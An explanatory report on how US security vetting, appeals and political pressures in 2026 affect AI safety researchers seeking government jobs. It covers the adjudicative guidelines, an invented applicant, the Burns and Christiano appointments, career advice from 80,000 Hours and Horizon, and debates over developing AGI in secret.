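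### The questionnaire and social media checks

The SF-86 is still in use. The White House budget office approved its replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). But DCSA began collecting the new form only in April 2026, for the five-year updates of people it had already vetted. The Performance Accountability Council does not expect the new form to cover all vetting until September 2027. New applicants were still getting the SF-86 in March 2026, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *DCSA Releases Individual Engagement Platform to Help Applicants Track Their Vetting Status*. In May, DCSA (2026) told cleared contractors they could use either form for their updates.

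The SF-86 asks about illegal drug use and arrests in the past seven years, while the new form generally asks about the past five. For marijuana, it asks about only the past 90 days, according to OPM's *Notice of Submission for a New Information Collection Common Form* (2023). OPM also narrowed the question on foreign contacts to people the applicant feels affection for, has a romantic relationship with or owes something to, and people who know something they could use as leverage against the applicant. The guidelines have not changed, so an investigator who finds a problem can still ask about earlier years.

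Neither form has a question about the applicant's views on AI or about whether they are an effective altruist. The questions about associations concern terrorism and the violent overthrow of the government. Lawful community ties can still come up through past jobs, referees or the applicant's own posts.

SEAD 5, the Security Executive Agent's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), allows agencies to look at an applicant's public posts but doesn't require them to, as ODNI explained in *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016). Agencies need the applicant's signed release first, and may collect only material that bears on the guidelines. That includes a post about taking LSD, but not a forecast of human extinction unless the post also contains something relevant, such as a call for violence.

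Investigators may read a paid newsletter, because posts behind a paywall count as public. They may not ask for passwords, make an applicant log in to a private account, send a friend request, or get someone else to do any of these things. These limits keep them out of a private group chat, although any member could describe it in an interview.

A lot of the debate about AI safety takes place on public forums, some of it under pseudonyms. If investigators find a damaging post, they must try hard to confirm that it concerns the applicant, and an agency cannot deny someone clearance solely because of an unverified post. These rules help in cases of mistaken identity, but not when the applicant wrote the post. SEAD 5 also does not stop investigators from reading published papers and articles.

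### Foreign colleagues, housemates and employers

Guideline B, on foreign influence, addresses the risk that someone abroad could persuade or pressure a cleared person into helping them. A foreign friend, relative or colleague is a concern only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of this. Adjudicators consider the country, including whether its government is known to target Americans for secrets, so a Chinese co-author will normally get more attention than a British one. But there is no blacklist of countries, as Walsh and colleagues noted. Casual, infrequent contact helps an applicant's case, as do deep ties in the United States.

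The guideline also covers connections that might tempt someone to pass protected technology to a foreign person or country. This could be awkward for AI safety researchers who want every developer, including Chinese ones, to use the best safety techniques. Publishing such techniques is generally lawful, but an investigator may want to know whether an applicant would also share secret work if they thought it would make the world safer.

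Guideline B also lists sharing a home with anyone, whatever their citizenship, as a concern if the relationship makes the applicant easier to pressure. The SF-86 uses "cohabitant" only for partners and people with a similar bond, so an ordinary housemate does not count as one. A foreign housemate who has become a close friend probably still belongs in the section on foreign contacts.

Past work for a foreign government, such as a job at Britain's AI Security Institute, can raise a concern under both Guideline C (foreign preference) and Guideline L (outside activities). An applicant who worked there can point out that Britain poses a low security risk and that the job has ended.

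Guideline L covers paid or voluntary work for any organisation, American or foreign, that analyses, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Many AI policy groups fit that description. The guideline exists because such work might conflict with the person's security duties or lead to a leak, whatever the group's opinions. Someone who wants to keep editing an AI policy newsletter after getting a clearance should report it, let the security office review it, and stop if told to. Adjudicators also examine financial holdings, including stakes in foreign businesses.

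In Arab News' *The US government vetting paradox*, the economist Nadim Shehadi argued that vetting favours the least-travelled applicants over people who understand other countries. One graduate student he knew gave up a research trip to a conflict region because they would have had to list every contact. Another declined to help organise a foreign dignitary's visit. Shehadi feared that AI tools would make this worse by flagging every foreign tie mechanically, and Defense One reports that DCSA is already trying AI for small vetting decisions. Both students acted before anyone had refused them, so their cases are better evidence of fear of vetting than of its results. An AI researcher who turns down a good Chinese collaborator out of the same fear still loses the collaboration, perhaps needlessly.

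### Allegiance, protests and arrests

Guideline A, on allegiance, covers sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism and sedition against the United States, as well as support for people who commit them. It does not cover arguing for a pause in AI development, a ban on superintelligence or a treaty with China, though it might well cover urging readers to blow up data centres.

The guideline also covers association or sympathy with groups that use force, or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means", to influence the government or stop officials from doing their jobs. That wording is broad enough that it might cover a protest group that blocks the entrance to a federal building, even if nobody is hurt. An applicant can answer the concern by showing that they didn't know about the group's unlawful aims and left when they learned of them, or that they were involved only briefly, out of curiosity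 or academic interest.

Adjudicators assess an arrest under Guideline J, which covers criminal conduct. They can consider evidence of a crime even if prosecutors dropped the case or never brought a charge. Under the guideline, a single minor offence is unlikely to affect the decision, but a pattern of them is more serious. It helps if time has passed and the applicant has had a good record since the offence.

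The adjudicator will also want to know whether the conduct is likely to happen again, which a committed activist may find hard to answer. The activist needn't renounce the cause but will probably have to convince the adjudicator that they would obey the law while holding a clearance.

### Drugs

Federal law prohibits agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and they cannot waive the rule. Adjudicators assess past use under Guideline H, considering how recent and frequent it was. Applicants can help their case by acknowledging the use, staying away from the people and places involved, and signing a statement that they will abstain and that any further use would be grounds for revoking the clearance. Adjudicators treat a stated intention to use drugs again as a separate concern. Someone who last took psychedelics five years ago but plans to resume after leaving government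 may therefore have a harder case than someone who stopped for good last year.

Taking a drug where it is legal does not avoid the problem, because the new questionnaire tells applicants to report drugs that are illegal under federal law even if state or foreign law allows them (ClearanceJobs, *Drug use and involvement excluding marijuana in the new security clearance application*, 2024). Drug use at a legal psychedelic retreat abroad would count. Living with someone who uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, can also raise a concern, according to Walsh and colleagues, which matters to anyone considering a large shared house.

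Agencies may add their own limits. The CIA will not hire anyone who has used marijuana within 90 days of applying, or any other illegal drug within 12 months, according to its *Ask Molly* (2020, updated 2023). Some agencies may want a longer gap.

### Why candour matters so much

Under Guideline E of SEAD 4, which covers personal conduct, refusing to cooperate with vetting or to answer lawful questions truthfully will "normally result in an unfavorable" decision. SEAD 4 has no such presumption for a foreign friend, an old arrest or past drug use. Lying on the questionnaire is also a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors cannot use an applicant's truthful answers about their own drug use against the applicant.

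An applicant who left something out can repair much of the damage by correcting the omission before an investigator raises it. It also helps if the omission resulted from a lawyer's or adviser's bad advice. Walsh and colleagues recommend telling the security officer immediately and keeping a record of who gave the advice.

Suppose an applicant tells the investigator that their essay on extinction was only a thought experiment, but three friends say in interviews that the applicant talks about extinction constantly. The applicant has turned a harmless opinion into a question about their honesty. It would have been safer to say that they believe what they wrote and that it is one reason they want the job.

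Guideline E also covers breaking promises to an employer and releasing proprietary information, and Guideline K covers careless or deliberate mishandling of protected information, including a company's. Colleagues in AI safety might admire a researcher who leaked an AI company's documents to expose a danger, but the researcher would still have to persuade an adjudicator that they can keep a secret they think the public should know.

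### An invented case

Suppose Maya, a 31-year-old American, applies for a model-testing job that requires TS/SCI access. She once wrote a popular essay arguing that AI may kill everyone and that governments should stop its development. She has published papers with a researcher in London and with another at a university in Beijing, whom she still messages about once a month. Until last year she shared a house in Berkeley with a German and an Indian. She has taken psilocybin, a psychedelic, three times, most recently two years ago. Three years ago police arrested her for blocking the entrance to an AI company's office, but prosecutors dropped the charge.

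| Fact | Guideline | Formal concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on AI risk | None | No |
| Co-author in Beijing | B (foreign influence) | Probably, since they are still in touch |
| Co-author in London | B | Probably not |
| Foreign housemates | B | Only if a close tie makes her easier to pressure |
| Psilocybin | H (drugs) | Yes |
| Arrest at a protest | J (criminal conduct), perhaps A (allegiance) | Yes, though a minor one |

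Questions about Maya's co-author in Beijing could take the longest to resolve. An investigator may ask how they met, what they discuss, who pays for his research and whether he has ever asked her for unpublished work. If they discuss only published papers, she has a good answer. Her application could fail if he has moved to a military laboratory and she stays with his family every summer.

She last used drugs more than 12 months ago, which puts her outside the CIA's limit, and using them three times is easier to explain than a habit. She would need to say honestly that she won't do it again. The arrest was for a single nonviolent act, and the investigator will probably want to know what the group stood for and whether she is still a member. She has moved out of the shared house, so her old housemates matter only if she is still close to them.

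The essay raises no formal concern. But someone who thinks everyone might die has an unusually strong motive to leak a secret if doing so might prevent it, so an investigator could reasonably ask what Maya would do if a classified test alarmed her and her superiors ignored it. She could answer that she would go to an inspector general or to Congress, as the law allows. If her essay had argued that officials have a duty to leak such results, the investigator would have a much better reason to worry, because that view is directly about how to handle secrets.

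Guideline E lets an adjudicator combine facts that would not justify refusal on their own, so Maya's drug use, arrest and foreign contacts could together suggest poor judgement. On these facts, she would still have a reasonable chance of approval, perhaps with a warning or conditions such as extra monitoring. Two agencies could reach different decisions about her. Her chances would fall sharply if she left the psilocybin off the form and an old housemate mentioned it to the investigator.

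### How to appeal

SEAD 4 gives a refused applicant the review procedures in Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. The agency must explain the refusal in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant can ask for the documents behind it, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appear in person before an official. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, most of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would harm national security. Deadlines vary, so Walsh and colleagues advise asking the security office or sponsoring agency about them.

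Contractors' staff have a separate process under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). They can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge, question witnesses and appeal to a board.

Courts offer applicants little help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and courts have mostly declined to do so since. They sometimes hear claims that an agency broke its own rules or violated the Constitution. An applicant denied clearance for a lawful opinion might have such a claim, but would need evidence that the opinion was the real reason.

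Some applicants never reach an appeal because an agency can withdraw a conditional job offer without formally refusing a clearance, for instance if it finds them unsuitable for the job. They may never learn whether the reason was an essay, a friend in Beijing or a budget cut.

### What is known about real decisions

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an agency refusing someone a clearance because of their writing about AI risk or ties to the AI safety community. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because agencies keep vetting files private and few refused applicants want to publicise the refusal. The Defense Department does publish many decisions in contractors' cases with the names removed, and a careful search of those might find one involving an AI researcher.

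At least one person with similar interests has held a very senior cleared post. Jason Matheny published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. In 2015 he became director of IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence community, and he later worked in the Biden White House. An interest in extinction risk therefore did not rule someone out then, though few people in Washington had strong feelings about AI safety in 2015. Political officials can also remove someone whose background the adjudicators have approved.

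## Political objections to government staff linked to AI safety groups

An AI safety researcher can satisfy all 13 adjudicative guidelines for a clearance and still fail to get a government job, or lose it soon after starting. Adjudicators decide only whether the government can trust a person with secrets. Agency heads and the White House decide whom to employ, and they may reject someone because they dislike that person's last employer or friends. The president can also revoke a clearance that an adjudicator has approved. Officials can now often drop a new recruit without giving a reason, whereas Oppenheimer's opponents had to put their case to a board in 1954.

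### Collin Burns and the testing centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct its AI testing centre, then called CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, and was known for experiments on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. On 27 February, Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was also designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could prevent military contractors from working with it.

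Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the Commerce Department had selected Chris Fall instead of Burns, who was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Neither gave a reason for dropping Burns.

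Other accounts say the White House made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out over his ties to the company. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people believed this explanation, and asked for the department's specific justification by 1 September.

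The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since someone four days into a job may well still be filling in forms, and "a different direction" is compatible with almost any motive. The evidence about the motive is second-hand. Khanna relied on press reports, so his letter doesn't independently confirm them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that funds a lot of AI safety work, so the outlet may be inclined to sympathise with Burns. But Mitchell, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, also said the appointment would have been significant because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic's name is the most likely explanation, and Commerce has not offered another.

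None of these accounts mentions a problem with Burns's vetting, or any objection to his opinions about AI risk. If they are right, he may have lost the job because of his link to Anthropic, and a university researcher with the same opinions might have kept it.

Burns also left at an unlucky time. About a week later, on 1 May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House was slowly moving towards welcoming the company back because its most advanced models were too powerful to ignore. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna's letter lists both him and Burns as ousted by the White House.

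### The September campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea. He told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Officials around Trump blamed effective altruism by name.

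A Defense Department account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI czar who still advised the president, said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. He had already claimed the previous November that a $1 billion plot by such groups explained why Americans distrusted AI (Roytburg, 2025).

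Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also cited Hegseth, who had accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", presumably referring to Anthropic's refusal. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the campaign as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

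The most detailed attack was a memo that began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Axios obtained a copy and reported that the author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The author claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp refer to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The main target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom the author counted among the builders of the movement's network. Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

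The administration's stated objection is that people who want to slow AI down would lose the United States its lead over China. Forlini suggested other reasons, including fear that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. The movement is also an easy political target. In its own 2024 survey, about 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated.

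The campaign doesn't seem to have led to a hiring rule. The reports describe posts, interviews and a memo, but none mentions an order to reject applicants with ties to effective altruism. The campaign also didn't stop Anthropic from joining Trump's safety pact later that month. But a Pentagon manager who has seen the department's slogan could still prefer another candidate without a rule. Michael oversees much of the military's AI research and joined Trump's AI task force in October, so the campaign is most likely to affect hiring in defence, where many of the jobs require a clearance.

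The campaign may not have persuaded many voters. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But a hiring official cares more about superiors' views than about polls, so public agreement with AI safety researchers may do little to help an individual applicant.

### Earlier objections to fellows and to Paul Christiano

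Suspicion of AI safety people in government began before Trump's second term. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that a single foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Politico was concerned that the fellows might push AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda, crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the same network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the findings for Fortune, called this influence covert.

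Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose guide to federal work on AI security recommends joining. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, its main programme trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, including in Senate offices and the Defense Department. Open Philanthropy was its first funder. Jason Matheny, the former IARPA director interested in extinction risk, once sat on its advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

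The next dispute concerned the testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were angry about the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped to develop the standard method of training them on human feedback. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Some also objected to the process, saying that the choice had come directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and that hardly anyone had known about it.

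The article relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how many people at NIST felt this way. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April and called the institute's new leaders, including Christiano, "the best in their fields", according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Christiano was still there in the summer of 2026, as head of AI safety, after the change of president, two changes of director and the removal of Burns. Transformer named him as an example of the centre's strong technical talent.

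Keeping the job has not given him or his colleagues much power. In June the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the model in question a few days before, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. A handful of people with access to the president, including Sacks and the Treasury Secretary, fought over the decision among themselves. Officials who distrust a group of experts do themselves less political damage by ignoring them than by firing them.

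### How good the critics' case is

Critics of AI safety staff can make a reasonable argument without believing in a plot, and some of them are on the left. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

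The critics' best point is that the same foundation has paid for research on AI risk, for fellows who advise politicians about it, and for a news outlet that reports on it. Although each grant may be defensible, a senator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a staff member and a journalist may count three independent opinions when all three depend on one donor. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

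Ties to AI companies strengthen these objections. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Time magazine found deep links to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, as Scribner noted. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. A government tester with such ties might have to judge a model built by former colleagues or by those colleagues' main competitor. Strict rules can also benefit large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

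Another objection is that unelected experts may all share the same priorities. If everyone on a small testing team thinks extinction is the main danger, they may design excellent tests for it and neglect fraud or discrimination. Outsiders could notice the gap and complain if the agency were open, but in classified work they may not know who wrote the tests or what the tests leave out. Defenders of cleared roles should therefore take this objection more seriously than they would for a job at a standards body.

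Horizon responds that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. This only partly answers the objection, because people who worry about AI are more likely to apply to such a programme. Defenders can also point out that outside groups have paid for scientific fellows in Congress since the 1970s, long before policymakers in Washington were interested in AI risk.

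A better reply is that the government needs these people. When NIST staff objected to Christiano, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Biden's order on AI had given the institute. Nearly everyone who has trained or tested a frontier model has worked for an AI company or an organisation close to one. If the government excluded them all, it would have to rely even more on what the companies chose to tell it.

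Federal law already deals with some of the financial problem. It is generally a crime for an employee to take part officially in a matter that affects their own financial interests, so a recruit who owns Anthropic shares would normally have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. The law does less about friendships, former funders and shared assumptions. The critics have a good case for publishing who pays for fellows and for putting people who disagree about AI risk on the same testing team, but a much weaker case for rejecting someone because of a belief that, if the poll is right, most Americans partly share.

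### Clearances withdrawn by name

Losing a clearance can do more damage than losing a job, because it closes off cleared work at every agency and contractor. Adjudicators normally consider one person's file at a time, but since January 2025 the administration has also withdrawn clearances from lists of named people.

On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order revoking any security clearances held by 50 people, according to Curlee. Nearly all were former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. A memorandum in March 2025 named 15 more people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials,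 whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence. Some had worked on the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and several had signed a 2019 letter critical of Trump.

One of the 37 was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI. His case shows that rare technical skill doesn't protect someone from being put on such a list. The announcement was about the handling of intelligence, so his inclusion isn't evidence of hostility to AI safety. The earlier lists mostly contained Trump's political opponents and people who had investigated or criticised him.

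Zaid sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore his clearance, finding that its loss had "concretely and dramatically" impeded his career. The government complied in January 2026, ten months after the memorandum. The order is a preliminary injunction, which means the judge thought Zaid would probably win but had not yet decided the case. The government reserved the right to revoke the clearance again on other grounds, and its appeal was still pending when Curlee wrote about it in August 2026.

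The appeal matters for anyone with a clearance and unpopular opinions. Building on the Supreme Court's 1988 *Egan* decision, the government argues that courts cannot review a clearance decision, whatever the motive. If it wins, a researcher who lost a clearance for publicly supporting a ban on superintelligence might have no remedy in court, even with written proof of the reason. If Zaid wins, that researcher could probably sue over retaliation, but would still need evidence of the motive, good lawyers and enough savings to wait. The process took Zaid most of a year, even though he is an expert on clearance law.

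### Jobs without appeal rights

Most career civil servants who have finished probation are hard to dismiss. The agency must first give them notice and reasons and let them reply, and they can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for policy-influencing jobs, removes these protections. It revives Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term. The Office of Personnel Management finalised the rule in February 2026, and the president decides which positions go into the category.

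Supporters argue that elected leaders need to be able to remove officials who obstruct their policies. Under Trump's order on the category, its members need not support him personally but must carry out his administration's policies faithfully. In practice, the difference could be hard to prove. A senior adviser on AI testing might keep telling her superiors that a 30-day review is too short. She may consider this honest advice while they may consider it obstruction, and she could not ask a board to review their judgment.

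According to Curlee, 97 per cent of the first positions moved into the category were at or above GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. A researcher who writes test questions at the NSA is therefore unlikely to be affected yet. The head of a testing programme, or an adviser who drafts AI policy for a cabinet secretary, is much more exposed. Political appointees never had these appeal rights, and White House staff generally serve for as long as the president wants them.

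Junior staff are vulnerable in a different way, because new federal employees usually spend a year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them fairly easily. In February 2025, NIST was expected to lay off its probationary staff, and Fortune (2025) warned that this might end the AI Safety Institute, which was so new that most of its people were on probation. The institute survived, but across the government the administration fired roughly 25,000 probationary employees in its first two months. A judge later found the firings unlawful and called the official rationale "a sham", but did not order agencies to take anyone back.

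These layoffs were based on length of service rather than belief, so they are not evidence of a political objection to AI safety. Still, a researcher who leaves a well-paid company job for the government has the least job security in the first year.

A friendship alone can also put a government employee's job at risk. Michael Feinberg, the former FBI agent, resigned after the bureau's deputy director threatened him with demotion and a polygraph over his friendship with a man the administration regarded as an enemy. According to Curlee, nothing in Feinberg's own record was at issue. AI safety is a small field in which many people have lived or worked together, and some of them have become prominent critics of the president's AI policy. Feinberg's experience suggests that a researcher could get into trouble over a friend's statements, though there is no known case of this in AI.

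### Which losses AI safety people have actually suffered

A failed application, a lost job and a lost clearance have different consequences, but people often conflate them when discussing the political risk. The evidence on people who work in AI safety also differs for each.

| | What the person loses | Possible remedy | Known cases among AI safety people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed application | A job they never started | Usually very little, since the agency may not give a reason | None confirmed; Burns's case might count, on Commerce's account |
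| Lost job | The post, though a later employer may be able to use the clearance | An appeal, except for people on probation, political appointees and those in Schedule Policy/Career | Burns, on most press accounts |
| Lost clearance | All work that needs classified access | An appeal within the agency; help from the courts is uncertain | None known |

Losing a post can do much less harm to a career than losing a clearance. Curlee was on loan from the CIA, so she was back at its headquarters within 48 hours of losing her White House post. Someone who loses a clearance has no such post to return to. A failed applicant usually still has their old job, unless they resigned too early, and can apply again under another administration.

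Failed applications are probably the most common of the three and the hardest to count, because a manager who sees a Horizon fellowship on a CV and moves on to the next candidate leaves no public record. If the September campaign has had an effect, it is probably on these applications, and the evidence could remain anecdotal for years.

Burns and Christiano worked in the same field, and the government chose both for the same centre. Christiano had the more visible ties to effective altruism and faced objections from the start, yet he kept his job under a president whose officials attack the movement. Burns lost his within days, apparently because of his recent job at Anthropic. Burns's higher rank may explain part of the difference, since a director attracts more attention than a technical expert, and the White House may not have thought about Christiano at all. Still, the comparison suggests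 that, in 2026 at least, having recently worked at Anthropic put a government job at greater risk than a long association with effective altruism did.

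## How career advisers and AI safety researchers have weighed the choice

Career advisers who help people into US government AI jobs mostly treat a security clearance as a practical matter. It takes months to get, some applicants will fail, and those who succeed become easier to hire. The advisers' published guidance includes little or nothing about how a clearance limits what a researcher can say publicly. AI safety researchers have written a good deal about secrecy, mostly about whether anyone should build advanced AI in secret rather than whether a particular person should take a secret job. Their arguments have to be adapted somewhat to help someone decide on a job offer.

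### Advice from 80,000 Hours and Horizon

In its current guide to government AI policy work, 80,000 Hours lists the intelligence agencies among the places to consider but never mentions clearances. It warns applicants about long hours, insecure jobs and burnout, and thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other jobs in AI governance. One harm it describes is that a government employee can help create the false impression that somebody has the risks of AI under control. 80,000 Hours does not connect this with secrecy, but an official who is not allowed to describe what a classified test found will have more trouble correcting that impression than one who can publish the result.

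80,000 Hours also advises people to become known before they apply, partly by writing about AI policy online. For someone who does this well, public writing may be their most useful work. They would then give up more by taking a cleared job than a little-known engineer would.

In its November 2025 article *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours gave its best guesses about where people could have the most influence on AI. It told readers that most White House jobs require a clearance, that getting one can take from a few months to more than a year, and that illegal drug use or worrying foreign ties could make it harder. In a footnote, it called a clearance a highly valuable credential because it improves the holder's chances of getting other cleared jobs. It did not discuss how a clearance might later restrict what the holder could say. The closest it came was a warning that White House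 staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they personally think, which applies equally to uncleared staff.

In the November article, 80,000 Hours listed the Defense Department among the especially promising places to work. But in its current guide, it warns of significant potential for harm there and says it has recommended few of the department's jobs. Both positions could be right, since a department can matter enormously and still offer few posts in which a newcomer would do good. The reservation is still notable because so much cleared AI work is military.

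In early 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* whether to stay under the new administration. Even before the turmoil, the employee had doubted that they were changing much. The adviser replied that staying could be worth it, because few government staff understood AI and its risks and the shortage might get worse. If the employee did leave, the adviser suggested nonprofits and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. The reply did not discuss clearances or speech, though the employee had not asked about either and may not have held a cleared job. The adviser also expected government to become somewhat more stable. The shortage did get worse, but government does not seem to have stabilised much, given the removal of Collin Burns and the loss of appeal rights for thousands of senior staff.

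The Horizon Institute for Public Service is closer to the hiring itself, since it places people in federal offices. Its guides to individual agencies, also published in narrated form as *US Federal Agency Profiles*, range from the National Security Council to the Agriculture Department. The White House guide discusses whether to work there at all, and spends longer on the disadvantages than on the advantages. Horizon wrote or updated most of these guides in 2024 and early 2025, and has since said some are a little out of date. It covers clearances in a separate guide.

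In June 2026, Horizon called on people to enter government soon and told them that a clearance would affect where they could work and how quickly they could start. It described clearances as "unusually valuable right now for immediate entry" but said that many relevant jobs don't need one, including some at the Energy Department, the Commerce testing centre, the Office of Personnel Management and the Treasury. It warned that applicants to the NSA and the other intelligence agencies often need a TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph, which can take a year or more. Horizon suggested that people might try public service for a while as an experiment, but did not mention that the duty of secrecy in a cleared job continues after they leave.

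There are innocent explanations for these gaps. Most jobs the two organisations recommend need no clearance, and 80,000 Hours may well discuss the subject in its one-to-one advising. Horizon depends on agencies to accept its fellows, so it has little incentive to dwell on the drawbacks of working for them. Still, a researcher who relied only on this published advice could apply for an NSA job with a good idea of how long they would wait but knowing almost nothing about what they would have to keep secret afterwards.

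### Arguments about building AI in secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI researchers to need clearances even if they never sought government roles. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, he argued that China would steal the leading companies' model weights and training methods unless their security improved enormously. He cited a security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably do so despite an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner expected researchers on such a project to need clearances and work in secure rooms, each seeing only part of the project. Their employers would monitor them constantly, and they would have much less freedom to leave.

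Aschenbrenner saw tight security partly as a safety measure. With a lead of a year or two over China, he argued, the United States would have some time to make its most powerful systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would force it to rush. Some people objected that tight security would slow American research. He replied that the country would do better to make progress at 90 per cent of the speed and keep its discoveries than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. This comparison is a little too simple, because it assumes that a rival could immediately make full use of whatever it stole.

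His model was early nuclear physics. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard urged American physicists to keep their fission results secret from the Nazis, and most of them resisted at first. In 1945, officials used secrecy to keep Szilard's own petition from reaching Truman. A researcher can help create a system of secrecy for a good reason and then have no say in how officials use it.

The government project has not begun. At the end of November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging the U.S. government, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The NSA's voluntary partnerships with companies cover only part of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

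Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks secrecy would make a catastrophe more likely. He made this case in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. He expected a company that built AGI to tell only its leaders, a few internal teams and part of the White House by default. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. This second group would bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak.

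Kokotajlo mainly worried that such a small group would overlook something, especially as those in charge would want to believe that they had not taken a terrible risk. He also feared that whoever controlled such a system could gain unprecedented power over everyone else. He predicted that a president who was already in on the project would see anyone who raised the alarm as a traitor, so telling the president might not help.

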